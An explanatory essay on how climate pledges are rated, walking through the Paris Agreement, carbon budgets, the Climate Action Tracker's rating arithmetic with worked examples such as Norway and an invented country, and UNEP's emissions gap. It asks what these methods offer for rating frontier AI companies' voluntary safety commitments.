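# Climate pledge assessment methods as models for rating frontier AI commitments

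## What do climate pledges and frontier AI commitments have in common?

A pledge is a public promise that no court or treaty body can enforce. Governments and companies have made thousands of them about greenhouse gas emissions. Since 2023, developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have made pledges about how they will test their models, secure them and decide whether to release them. In both fields, whoever makes the pledge usually has a large say in its wording, and the harm would fall mostly on other people. Independent groups have graded climate pledges since 2009, so they have many more years of practice than anyone who wants to grade AI companies' pledges.

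### The Paris Agreement

Most countries' climate pledges now come under the Paris Agreement, which governments adopted in December 2015 after trying two very different approaches. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set legally binding emission limits for developed countries and created a compliance body with an enforcement branch, but few countries were willing to accept further limits when the first round ended. Under the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, which had no legal force, countries chose their own pledges, and some worded them so vaguely that nobody could tell what they had promised. In *Paris Agreement* (2021), the legal scholar Daniel Bodansky describes the treaty as a "Goldilocks" solution between the two, with legally binding procedures but non-binding pledges.

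Article 2 of the *Paris Agreement*, a treaty under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), sets a shared goal of keeping global warming since pre-industrial times to "well below 2 °C" and trying to stop it at 1.5 °C. The agreement does not divide this goal among countries. Each country writes its own climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and submits a new one every five years. Each plan should go further than the last and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition", which the country judges for itself. The plans go into a public registry. Countries also report their emissions and progress, and experts review the reports. Every five years, beginning in 2023, all the parties assess their collective progress in a "global stocktake", which is meant to inform the next round of plans.

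A country must have an NDC and pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving it, but it has no legal duty to reach the target. Article 15 requires the treaty's compliance committee to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive", so a country that misses its target faces embarrassment but no sanction under the treaty.

The case for such a loose system is that countries join it. *The Paradox of Pledging* (2021), from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a research organisation, argues that strict rules can deter the large countries whose participation matters most, while pledges that countries write themselves may settle at the lowest common denominator. IISD had found no systematic study comparing how ambitious pledges are under the two designs, so the second risk was more a concern than a finding. The first round of Paris pledges did fall short, though, and Bodansky notes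 that the parties acknowledged the gap in the decision adopting the agreement.

### The carbon budget

They could acknowledge it because climate scientists can convert a temperature limit into an amount of carbon dioxide. The warming that carbon dioxide causes is nearly proportional to the total people have ever emitted, so keeping warming below a given level means keeping that total below a given amount. The part of that amount not yet emitted is the carbon budget. Who emits a tonne, and in which year, makes almost no difference to the warming it causes.

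Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, work out the budget for 1.5 °C as follows. Human activity had warmed the planet by 1.24 °C on average over the decade 2016–2025, and they expect gases and particles other than carbon dioxide to add another 0.10 °C. That leaves 0.16 °C. Their central estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide causes 0.45 °C of warming, so 0.16 °C corresponds to about 360 billion tonnes, counted from the middle of the decade. From this they subtract about 220 billion tonnes, nearly all of it carbon dioxide that people emitted between the middle and the end of the decade, with a small allowance for effects such as thawing permafrost. Their published figure is 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, for an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C. (The rounded steps above would give 140.)

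The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) gives a later estimate of 150 billion tonnes for the remaining budget. The group also projects emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes for 2026. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026), which covers the same figures, describes this as a record high. At that rate the budget would last less than four years.

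These numbers are less certain than they look. Forster and colleagues estimate that larger or smaller cuts in other emissions, such as methane, could raise or lower the budget by around 200 billion tonnes, which is more than the whole budget. Their estimate is also about 370 billion tonnes lower than the one that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body, gave for the start of 2020. Emissions since then explain only about 250 billion tonnes of the drop, and most of the rest comes from better models and a higher estimate of the warming so far. The budget also depends on the chosen odds of staying within the temperature limit, since a budget for a two-in-three chance is smaller than one for an even chance. Even so, two analysts who disagree about a country's target can trace their disagreement to a particular input, because both are counting tonnes towards the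 same temperature limit.

### What AI companies have promised

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House, the first major set of AI pledges to a government. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16. The signatories promised to have their models "red-teamed" (attacked on purpose to find dangerous behaviour), share information about risks, protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and encourage outsiders to report flaws. The other four commitments concern marking AI-generated content, reporting publicly on what models can and cannot do, researching risks to society, and using AI on problems such as climate change and cancer. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang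 and colleagues, 2025) scored the signatories and found the wording often too vague to settle whether a company had done enough. For example, one clause commits companies "generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Nobody set up a way to monitor the promises, and the public reports were the only evidence the companies had promised to publish.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, with 16 signatories from several continents. Each company promised to decide in advance at what point a severe risk from its models would become intolerable, and to explain how it would keep the risk below that point. In the extreme case, if it could not do so, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. The companies set these limits themselves, with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments. Each company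 also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for finding and limiting severe risks from its frontier models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one when they signed in Seoul, and other companies followed. Most frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability in a model at which the company must have stronger safeguards in place. A typical threshold is the ability to give someone with little training real help in making a biological weapon. The company describes how it will test for that ability, which safeguards it will add if a model has it, and who inside the company decides. It can revise the framework later, but the Seoul text commits it to explaining the changes publicly. Frameworks are the AI documents most like NDCs,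 because each signatory writes its own plan under a shared agreement.

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Zhipu and DeepSeek, signed domestic Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) found that these closely resemble the Seoul text, in places word for word, with promises of red-teaming, openness about what models can do, and internal structures for safety. They go further on data security and open-source models, but they do not centre on red lines as the Seoul text does. Singer tentatively suggests that the Chinese government wanted to signal support for AI and saw red lines as too restrictive. An industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry led the effort, and an earlier pledge from the same alliance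 laid the ground for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Chinese signatories may therefore have some reason to expect similar laws to follow the voluntary text.

In September 2026, six companies signed the newest pledge in the series, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", with President Trump (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

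Like the Paris Agreement, none of these AI pledges carries a penalty, and the frameworks, like national climate pledges, are written by those who make the promises. But the AI pledges lack most of the procedures that support the Paris promises, including a fixed renewal date, a common reporting format and a joint stocktake. IISD gives a climate example of what can happen without such procedures. Businesses and others made promises under the New York Declaration on Forests, but there was no reporting system to hold them to account, and many of the promises went unfulfilled.

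### Ambition, depth and compliance

Compliance means that the maker of a pledge does what it promised. Ambition is how much a pledge promises relative to a benchmark, the standard a rater grades against. Depth is how far a pledge requires its maker to depart from what it would have done anyway. Compliance is often the easiest of the three to check, so raters may be tempted to check only that.

The classic argument against stopping there comes from political science. In the early 1990s, scholars including Abram and Antonia Chayes observed that states mostly keep their international agreements, with very little enforcement. They argued that when states fall short, the usual causes are ambiguous wording, lack of capacity or events outside the state's control, and that the remedy is help and transparency, since punishment is costly and rarely fits the case. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in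 *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, largely accepted the observation but rejected the lesson these scholars drew from it.

They compare the scholars to a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals are down by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that has made no cuts. She counts about equally few mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which agreements to make, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to break. We therefore cannot tell from a high compliance rate alone whether states will keep any promise or only make promises that are easy to keep.

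Downs and colleagues add a model to explain why deep promises are harder to keep. Two states have tariffs of 100 percent and could both gain by lowering them, but each would gain still more, for a while, by cheating. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. In their numerical example, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent, while even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut much above 37 percent. These figures depend on the assumed payoffs, and emissions and AI safeguards differ from tariffs, but the general point carries over better. Where the penalty for breaking a promise is small, the promises people keep will tend to be those that require little sacrifice.

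A well-kept pledge need not be shallow, and Downs and colleagues see nothing wrong with modest agreements. They concede that depth is hard to measure, because nobody observes what a state would have done without the treaty. They suggest estimating this from the situation at signing or the trend before it, and call both estimates quite crude.

Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes a year. Its old coal plants are going to close anyway, which will cut emissions to 82 million by 2035. The country pledges a 20 percent cut by then, to 80 million, and in 2035 it emits 79 million. It has kept its pledge, but the pledge required only 2 million tonnes of cuts beyond the plant closures. If the benchmark for ambition in 2035 is 50 million, the pledge also falls 30 million tonnes short of it.

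Suppose an AI company has tested every frontier model for help with biological weapons before release for two years, and now promises to keep doing so. It tests all five of the models it then releases, so its record is perfect, but the promise has changed nothing. A second company promises to hold back each model until an outside laboratory has repeated the tests, which takes two months. It waits for four models but breaks its promise on the fifth because a rival is about to release. Anyone who counts only kept promises will rank the first company higher, even though the second company's promise delayed four releases.

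A rating therefore has to cover the content of a pledge as well as its fulfilment. Wang and colleagues made a similar point about AI when they recommended that companies report publicly on each commitment, for instance after six months, partly so that outsiders can see whether the companies did anything they would not have done otherwise.

### Rating with and without a number

Climate analysts examine the content of pledges in four main ways. The Climate Action Tracker compares a country's targets and policies with two benchmarks. One is its fair share, the part of the global effort it owes under a stated principle of fairness. The other is a modelled domestic pathway, the path for emissions inside its borders that meets the global limit at the lowest modelled cost. Academic researchers compare NDCs with the temperature goal, with competing ideas of fairness and with one another. The Net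 Zero Tracker checks net-zero pledges, which aim to balance remaining emissions with removals from the air, against integrity criteria such as interim targets and a published plan. The Science Based Targets initiative offers companies validation, a formal check that a target meets its published standard.

Much of climate pledge assessment relies on the carbon budget, and AI has no equivalent. No agreed unit exists for adding the danger from one company's models to the danger from another's, and no one knows how much a company's safety measures change the chance of a catastrophe. Governments and companies also have not agreed on how large a chance would be acceptable. An outsider can check whether a company has published a capability threshold and run the tests it promised, but has no budget from which to calculate where the threshold should be.

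## How does the Climate Action Tracker rate a country?

The Climate Action Tracker is a project of the research organisations Climate Analytics and NewClimate Institute. It has rated governments since 2009, and by 2021 it covered about 40 of them. To grade a country's targets and policies, the tracker's analysts first work out how much the country could emit in a given year while the world stays within the shared temperature limit.

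### From targets to targets and policies

Until August 2021 the Tracker rated only a government's target, and only against the country's fair share. The Climate Action Tracker's *CAT rating methodology* (2021) explains why this changed. The carbon budget had shrunk so far since 2009 that every country had to start moving towards zero emissions immediately. Many ideas of fairness, however, allow poorer countries to keep emitting at high levels. Ethiopia, Kenya and The Gambia did well on fairness even though their emissions were not falling. The Tracker therefore added a second benchmark, the modelled domestic pathway, to show how far emissions in each country have to fall, whoever pays for the cuts. It also began to rate policies, because a target alone does not show whether a government is acting to meet it.

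A country's current policies also give a rough idea of its pledge's depth. The Tracker projects the country's emissions assuming those policies take full effect. If the projection is below the target, the target requires nothing new. In a 2026 press release, for instance, the Tracker reported that India's existing policies would probably bring it to its new 2035 target for non-fossil power capacity by 2030 or earlier. The projection is an imperfect guide to depth because an earlier pledge may have prompted some of the current policies.

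Since the revision, the overall rating has combined up to four elements.

| Element | What the analysts look at | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and action | Projected 2030 emissions under current policies | Fair share or domestic pathway, whichever gives the better rating |
| Domestic target or internationally supported target | What the country plans to achieve inside its borders, alone or with foreign help | Modelled domestic pathway |
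| Fair share target | What the country promises to do with its own resources, at home or abroad | Fair share |
| Climate finance | Public money for cutting emissions in other countries | Money given per tonne of cuts owed abroad |

The second element depends on whether a country needs foreign help to cut its emissions. A rich country should be able to cut its emissions with its own money, so the analysts rate the part of its NDC that it plans to achieve at home. Many poorer countries set two targets, an unconditional one and a more ambitious one that depends on foreign support. The analysts compare the conditional target with the domestic pathway and the unconditional target with the fair share.

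The Climate Action Tracker's analysts also have conventions for ranges and unclear pledges. If a government promises a range, they usually rate the weaker end, because the government has committed to no more than that. If their own projection of emissions under current policies is a range, they usually take the middle. If a government does not say whether it will buy emission cuts abroad, they assume it will make all the cuts at home.

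The Climate Action Tracker's current *CAT rating methodology* has five categories. For targets and policies, each category corresponds to the warming that would result if every country did the same.

| Category | Warming if every country did the same |
|---|---|
| 1.5°C Paris Agreement compatible | Limited to 1.5 °C in 2100 |
| Almost sufficient | Below 2 °C, but not well below |
| Insufficient | 2–3 °C |
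| Highly insufficient | 3–4 °C |
| Critically insufficient | Above 4 °C |

In late 2026 the Tracker gave Canada an overall rating of "Highly insufficient" and the United States "Critically insufficient". It doesn't assign warming ranges to overall ratings because they combine different elements.

### The fair share range

Governments have never agreed on what a fair contribution would be. The Tracker's analysts collect the answers that researchers have published rather than picking one themselves. Climate Action Tracker's *Fair share* describes a database of more than 40 studies, plus the analysts' own calculations where data are missing. Each study calculates how much countries may emit under some principle of fairness.

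The analysts sort the studies into seven groups. One group assigns the most effort to countries with large past emissions, and another to countries with the greatest ability to pay. Two groups aim for equal emissions per person, one in each year and the other in total over time. Of the remaining three, one combines past emissions with wealth and need, one equalises the cost of cuts relative to the size of the economy, and one brings countries in by stages. Each group gets the same total weight, however many studies it contains. The analysts then drop the lowest and highest 5 percent of the weighted results, and the rest form the country's fair share range.

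These ranges can be very wide. Before the revision, for example, Singapore's range for 2030 ran from roughly its 2000 emissions down to below zero. A government could therefore defend almost any target as fair by choosing a study that supports it. If every government chose the study most lenient to itself, total emissions would be far too high.

The Tracker solves this by calculating what would happen if every country took the same relative position in its own range. Climate Action Tracker's *Comparability of effort* explains the calculation most clearly. It describes the method used before September 2021, but the current method keeps the same principle.

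Suppose the world has only two countries. Country A's fair share range for 2030 runs from 20 to 100 million tonnes, and country B's from 50 to 250 million. Together they emit 70 million tonnes if both choose the bottom of their range, and 350 million if both choose the top. Now suppose the global pathway for 1.5 °C allows 98 million tonnes in that year. This is one tenth of the way up from 70 to 350, so each country's limit is one tenth of the way up its own range. That gives 28 million tonnes for A and 70 million for B, which add up to 98 million. If the pathway for 2 °C allows 154 million, the limits are three tenths of the way up, at 44 and 110 million.

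A target of 50 million tonnes for country A is within its fair share range, so it would be fair according to some published study. But it is above the 2 °C limit of 44 million, so the Tracker would rate it "Insufficient" at best. Country A could emit that much in a 2 °C world only if country B made a comparatively greater effort. The limits for 2, 3 and 4 °C are set to give a two-thirds chance of staying below those temperatures, but the limit for 1.5 °C requires only an even chance of being below it in 2100.

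This method makes countries comparable without deciding what fairness requires, but it still involves ethical choices. One is giving seven groups equal weight, especially because the groups overlap. Ability to pay plays a part in three of the seven, so it has more influence than it would if each principle counted once. Another difficulty is that the 1.5 °C limit is close to the bottom of each country's range, where the strictest studies are. Those studies may be based on past emissions for one country and on wealth for another, so the two countries' limits may reflect different principles.

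Kate Dooley of the University of Melbourne, quoted in Cision's *Bias Found in Prominent “Fair Share” Assessments of Global Climate Action*, argues that studies of this kind should openly state the moral implications of their assumptions. The legal scholar Violetta Ritz is more favourable, finding in *Towards a Methodology for Specifying States’ Mitigation Obligations* (2022) that one of the modelling tools the Tracker uses offers the best approach available.

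### The modelled domestic pathway

The analysts use integrated assessment models to work out how far emissions should fall inside each country. These computer models of the economy, energy, land use and climate calculate the cheapest way to meet a temperature limit. They assign cuts to the places where cutting costs least, regardless of who is to blame for past emissions or who can afford to pay.

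Climate Action Tracker's *Modelled domestic pathways* describes how the analysts derive a limit for one country from such models. They began with 414 scenarios from 13 global models, which the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 °C used. They excluded scenarios that depend on removing implausibly large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air, such as more than 5 billion tonnes a year by 2050 from burning plants for energy and burying the carbon. Then they adjusted the remaining scenarios to match recorded emissions in 2015.

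The models give results for five world regions, so the analysts divide each region's emissions among its countries. For most sectors, they assume that the difference between a country's emissions per dollar of economic output and its region's will gradually disappear by 2100. For farming, they assume that each country keeps its 2015 share of the region's emissions. Finally, they group the scenarios by the warming they lead to and take the median for each group as the country's limit.

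A country with a carbon-heavy economy gets a larger allowance in the early years because its path starts from its current emissions. The Tracker warns that the models probably underestimate how fast rich countries could cut emissions. The models rely heavily on forests and other land in poorer countries to absorb carbon, and they also assume fossil fuels stay in use longer than more detailed studies suggest is necessary. The Tracker therefore treats the 1.5 °C pathway as the least that a rich country should do at home.

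In September 2023 the Tracker's analysts began to replace these pathways with new ones from the scenario database of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report. Each country's benchmark changed when its assessment was next updated. The Tracker's method page still describes the 2018 scenarios and does not show how far the limits moved. This is a weakness in a public rating, because a country can change category when the scenarios change, even if its pledge and policies stay the same.

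### Money for cuts abroad

For most rich countries, the fair share limit is far below the domestic pathway. It can be below zero, a level no country can reach just by cutting its own emissions. The Tracker expects these countries to follow the domestic pathway and make up the difference by paying for cuts in other countries. For poorer countries, the fair share limit is usually above the domestic pathway, and the gap measures how much help they should receive.

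The analysts rate finance only for developed countries. They divide the public money a country gives each year by the average number of tonnes of emissions it is responsible for cutting abroad. They leave out private money, support for fossil fuels, and projects in which climate is only a side benefit. In the 2021 version, less than $17 per tonne was "Highly insufficient" and more than $67 was "Good", the top category for finance. The $17 threshold comes from rich countries' 2009 promise to provide $100 billion a year.

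The amount given is worth up to 200 points. A rising trend, commitments to give more, and ending support for fossil fuels overseas are worth up to 25 points each. The analysts divide the total by the maximum of 275. They do not convert the result into a temperature, because nobody can reliably estimate how many tonnes of emissions a given sum will save.

### From four ratings to one

As described in 2021, the Climate Action Tracker combines the elements in three steps. First, it raises a country's fair share rating to match its finance rating if the finance rating is better. Second, it averages the result with the rating of the domestic or internationally supported target. Third, it averages this combined target rating with the policy rating, so promises and policies each count for half. If the result is between two categories, the country gets the worse one.

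Suppose an invented rich country, Velmark, has domestic pathways for 1.5, 2, 3 and 4 °C that allow emissions of 60, 75, 95 and 115 million tonnes in 2030. Its fair share limits for the same temperatures are −10, 20, 50 and 80 million tonnes. Velmark has promised to limit its emissions to 62–65 million tonnes, entirely through cuts at home, but current policies would lead to 68–76 million. It is also responsible for an average of 40 million tonnes of emissions cuts abroad each year, and gives $1 billion a year towards them, or $25 per tonne. That is halfway through the "Insufficient" band and earns roughly 75 points. The rising trend in its contributions, a promise to give more, and an unfulfilled promise to stop funding fossil fuels add another 50. The total is 125 out of 275, or about 0.45, which is also "Insufficient".

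The 2021 description gives no scores for the five main categories, but we can number them from 5 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Element | Velmark's figure | Category | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies, against domestic pathway | 72 million tonnes | Almost sufficient | 4 |
| Domestic target | 65 million tonnes | Almost sufficient | 4 |
| Fair share target | 65 million tonnes | Highly insufficient | 2 |
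| Climate finance | 0.45 | Insufficient | 3 |

Finance lifts the fair share score from 2 to 3. Averaging that with the domestic target's 4 gives 3.5, and averaging 3.5 with the 4 for policies gives 3.75, which is between "Insufficient" and "Almost sufficient". Velmark is therefore rated "Insufficient", although its score is much nearer to the higher category.

The 2021 description does not specify whether the analysts round the 3.5 before the next step. Rounding down to the poorer category at each step would never change the final rating. Rounding up would turn Velmark's 3.5 into a 4 and make its overall rating "Almost sufficient".

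The Tracker's two published examples fit this arithmetic, though they do not settle the rounding question. In 2021 Japan scored 4 for its domestic target, 3 for its fair share target and 3 for its policies. Its finance score of 1 was too low to raise the result, which was 3.25, or "Insufficient". Ethiopia scored 5 for both policies and fair share but only 2 for its internationally supported target, which gave 4.25, or "Almost sufficient". The analysts also allow for special circumstances, such as a missing unconditional target, so the arithmetic may not reproduce every rating.

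### Net zero targets and forests

The Tracker assesses net zero targets separately from the overall rating, using a ten-part checklist that covers matters such as scope and transparency. It keeps them separate because a country without a strong target for 2030 is unlikely to reach net zero decades later. Including them would also let a government improve its rating with a promise that its successors would have to keep.

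The Tracker leaves out forests and other land use because these emissions and removals jump from year to year, and a fire or drought can release carbon that trees took decades to store. The data are also poor, and governments have used growing forests to obscure a lack of progress on fossil fuels. The Tracker flags countries where land use matters most, for example those where land-use emissions or removals have averaged more than 20 percent of all other emissions over the past 20 years.

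### Norway

In June 2025 Norway promised to cut its emissions to 70–75 percent below the 1990 level by 2035. The Climate Action Tracker's *2035 NDC* (2025) estimates that this means emitting 14–17 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year, excluding forests. Norway's domestic pathway for 1.5 °C allows 21 million tonnes, so the target is compatible with 1.5 °C on that benchmark. But Norway's fair share limit for 1.5 °C is −25 million tonnes, which means it would have to eliminate its own emissions and pay for a further 25 million tonnes of cuts elsewhere. The target exceeds that limit by around 40 million tonnes, more than the country is likely to emit in 2030.

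Norway's overall rating, in the Climate Action Tracker's *Norway*, is "Almost sufficient". It uses targets for 2030, so the 2035 target does not yet count towards it, but the same pattern appears. Norway's 2030 target is compatible with the 1.5 °C domestic pathway, which scores 5. Against the fair share it is "Insufficient", which scores 3, and "Insufficient" climate finance does not raise that. The target average is 4. Current policies are "Almost sufficient", also 4, because they would cut emissions by only 27 percent by 2030 when Norway has promised at least 55 percent. The overall score is therefore exactly 4. (One sentence of the Tracker's overview gives the overall rating as "Insufficient", but this contradicts the rest of the page.)

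Before the 2021 revision, when only the fair share counted, Climate Action Tracker rated Norway "Insufficient", according to its *Norway* target page. Norway has since strengthened its 2030 target, but its fair share rating is still "Insufficient". Its overall rating is higher because of the weight the newer method gives to domestic emissions cuts.

The good result for 2035 is also less secure than it looks. Norway plans to count carbon absorbed by its forests towards the target, although its 1990 baseline excludes them. It has not said how much it expects the forests to contribute, so the Tracker has to estimate the target without them. The Government of Norway (2025) also reserves the right to use carbon credits from outside the European Economic Area "if deemed necessary". These credits pay for emissions cuts in other countries, not in Norway. At the weaker end of the target, 17 million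 tonnes, credits for more than 4 million tonnes would allow domestic emissions to exceed the 21 million that the 1.5 °C pathway permits.

Norway contributes most to warming through the oil and gas it exports. Burning these fuels abroad causes more than ten times the emissions Norway produces at home, but the usual accounting rules assign those emissions to the countries that burn the fuel. The Tracker criticises the exports at length in its text but doesn't count them in Norway's rating.

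### What does averaging hide?

Norway is currently rated "Almost sufficient", as Ethiopia was in 2021, but for nearly opposite reasons. Norway's target is strong enough at home but falls well short of its fair share. Ethiopia easily met its fair share but had no strong plan for using foreign help to limit its emissions. A reader who sees only the rating cannot tell which situation a country is in or what its government should do next.

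In a more extreme case, a government that makes two perfect promises but has critically insufficient policies averages 3. So does a government with perfect policies and two critically insufficient targets. Both are rated "Insufficient", even though one falls far short of its promises and the other far exceeds them. Policies, domestic target and fair share (after any help from finance) each have five possible scores, which makes 125 combinations, and 47 of them are rated "Insufficient". The overall rating is therefore not very informative in the middle of the scale, although the top category is demanding because it requires a perfect score on all three.

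Averaging also gives the two benchmarks less equal weight than the Tracker intends. Policies count for half the rating, and the analysts rate them on whichever benchmark is more lenient for the country. One of the two target ratings, worth another quarter, uses the same benchmark, so three quarters of each country's rating comes from the easier test. Norway's rating therefore depends three quarters on the domestic pathway and one quarter on fairness, while Ethiopia's proportions are reversed. The Tracker does this to avoid blaming poor countries for failing to make cuts they cannot afford.

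The shared scale can also hide improvement. The Tracker says Norway's finance would be "Almost sufficient" if the country delivered a proposed increase. That would raise Norway's combined target score from 4 to 4.5 and its overall score from 4 to 4.25, but its overall category would not change.

A rater could base the overall rating on a country's worst element instead of an average. Norway would then be rated "Insufficient", which would make its weak record on fairness obvious. But Ethiopia would have been rated "Highly insufficient" in 2021, despite meeting its fair share, because of a target that depended on other countries' money. Averaging is arguably fairer for poor countries, but letting a strong target offset a weak one is much harder to justify for a rich country that can afford to act on every element.

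## How do researchers judge whether the Paris pledges are ambitious enough?

The Climate Action Tracker rates countries one at a time, but warming depends on total emissions. Since 2010 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) has published an annual Emissions Gap Report, which adds up the emissions expected under all the pledges and compares the sum with the level that would meet the temperature goal. Judging whether one country has promised enough also requires a theory of how to divide that level fairly among countries, which UNEP's comparison doesn't need. Researchers who start from different theories sometimes reach opposite verdicts. They also have to judge how likely countries are to keep their pledges.

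### The emissions gap

UNEP's researchers first estimate what global emissions would be in a given year, now usually 2035, if every country delivered its NDC. They then subtract that year's emissions in a scenario that meets the temperature goal to get the emissions gap.

The newest edition came out in October 2026, and Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints much of its summary. Global emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent, a unit that counts methane and other gases by their warming effect. The NDCs would cut this by 11–15 percent by 2035, to about 50 billion tonnes at best, but UNEP's scenario for 1.5 °C requires a cut of 45 percent, to about 32 billion. UNEP puts the gap at 16 billion tonnes, slightly less than these percentages imply, and the gap to a scenario for staying below 2 °C at 6 billion. Both gap estimates assume that poorer countries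 also meet the targets that depend on foreign help.

A year earlier the gap for 1.5 °C had been 23 billion tonnes in the best case, according to the Mail & Guardian. The new figure is smaller because UNEP changed the benchmark. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist and one of the report's lead authors, warned that the smaller gap "is NOT a sign of progress". The old scenario allowed warming to exceed 1.5 °C by less than 0.1 °C and assumed that countries would start making deep cuts in 2020. They did not, and UNEP now calls a larger breach "imminent and unavoidable", as Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports. In the new "lowest possible" scenario, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8 °C and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5 °C by 2100. Against the old benchmark, the gap would have grown to 25 billion tonnes.

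When a benchmark depends on what is still achievable, governments that delay for long enough get an easier standard, at least for a while. UNEP handles this problem well by printing the gap to the old benchmark beside the gap to the new one. The new scenario is still difficult. It requires average cuts of 5.7 percent a year from 2025 to 2035, while the old one required 5.0 percent a year from 2019. It also requires removing roughly 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, and UNEP is unsure whether that is possible. The scenario assumes that stringent cuts began in 2025, but UNEP published it after that year had ended.

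### From tonnes to degrees

How much the planet warms depends on emissions over many decades, so the gap in 2035 alone doesn't determine it. Because most NDCs stop at 2035, researchers have to make assumptions about emissions for the rest of the century. The Climate Action Tracker's *Global emissions and temperature* describes one way to do this.

The Tracker's analysts have their own projections for countries that produced 81 percent of global emissions in 2010. For the others, they use a separate tool that quantifies NDCs, or they assume business as usual. They add the countries up into five world regions and see where each region's emissions fall within a large set of published scenarios. If, for example, a region's emissions in the last year of its pledges are higher than in 70 percent of the scenarios, the analysts assume they stay higher than in 70 percent of the scenarios every year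 until 2100. In effect, they assume each region's level of effort stays about the same after its pledges end. Finally, the analysts add emissions from shipping, aviation and deforestation and run a simplified climate model many times, varying how strongly the climate responds. They publish the middle result as their warming figure.

UNEP also assumes that countries continue with similar efforts after their pledges end. The table sets its latest projections for 2100, which IIASA's *New UN report lays out emissions cuts needed for return to 1.5°C* (2026) summarises, beside those in the Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026). (IIASA, the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, led the work on UNEP's scenarios.)

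| Promises counted | UNEP, October 2026 | Climate Action Tracker, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None, only current policies | 2.8 °C | 2.7 °C |
| NDCs | 2.6 °C | 2.6 °C |
| NDCs and binding long-term targets | – | 2.1 °C |
| NDCs and all net zero targets | 2.1 °C | 1.9 °C |

The two columns are not strictly comparable. In past editions, UNEP has quoted the temperature that the world has a two-in-three chance of staying below, whereas the Tracker quotes the median, which is lower for the same emissions. The columns are not independent either, because UNEP uses some of the Tracker's data.

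Small year-to-year changes in projected warming are weak evidence of changes in what governments have promised. UNEP's projection for the NDCs has risen from 2.3–2.5 °C in 2025 to 2.6 °C. IIASA attributes the rise to changes in who takes part in the Paris Agreement and to revised estimates of past emissions, and says the new NDCs made a negligible difference. The Tracker's projection for current policies rose from 2.6 to 2.7 °C, which the Tracker attributes mostly to better data. *World goes over climate cliff* (Beament, 2026) notes that the projection was also 2.7 °C from 2021 to 2024. The same caution applies to decreases. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) lowered the projection for current policies from 3.1 to 2.8 °C, but changes in method accounted for about 0.1 °C of that year's improvement.

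### Who is doing their fair share?

Researchers also assess countries individually, because a global gap of 16 billion tonnes does not show which countries should close it. In October 2023 the Climate Vulnerable Forum, a group of 58 countries especially exposed to climate change, published a Traffic Light Assessment of nearly every country's 2030 target. Pacheco (2023) reports that 99 of 197 countries got a green light, meaning their target was a fair contribution to limiting warming to 1.5 °C. Five got orange, 84 got red, and nine had too little data. Two months later, Kirk (2023) used Climate Action Tracker data in *How all of G20 is missing climate goals* to show that no member of the G20, the group of the largest economies, had policies consistent with 1.5 °C and its fair share.

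These findings conflict less than they seem to. Most of the countries rated green are poor or small. The rating went to 44 of the 54 countries in the African group, but the whole group produces only 6.8 percent of global emissions. The G20 produces 78.5 percent, and its only members rated green were the United Kingdom, India and Indonesia. The Tracker covers only about 40 governments, including most of the largest emitters, so it leaves out most of the countries that did well. Kirk's finding also concerns policies, while the Traffic Light Assessment covers only targets.

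The thresholds differ too. CVF-V20's *Fair Share Pathways to Combat Global Climate Breakdown* explains that a target is green if it is no higher than the average of two groups of scenarios, including some in which warming overshoots 1.5 °C before coming back down.

The remaining difference comes from the idea of fairness behind each rating. Most published ideas of a fair share draw on three principles also in the Tracker's range: responsibility for past emissions, ability to pay, and equal emissions per person.

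The Climate Vulnerable Forum's *Traffic Light Assessment* combines population, past emissions and wealth in one formula. It takes the total the world may emit between 1950 (or 1990) and 2100 and divides it among countries by population, so a country that has already used much of its share has little left. It counts only part of past emissions, because older technology emitted more for the same service. It also adjusts for wealth, using either economic output or the UN's human development index, which includes health and education.

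Poor countries with low emissions do well under this formula. The Tracker's limit for 1.5 °C is near the strict end of a range drawn from many formulas, so a target can pass one test and fail the other.

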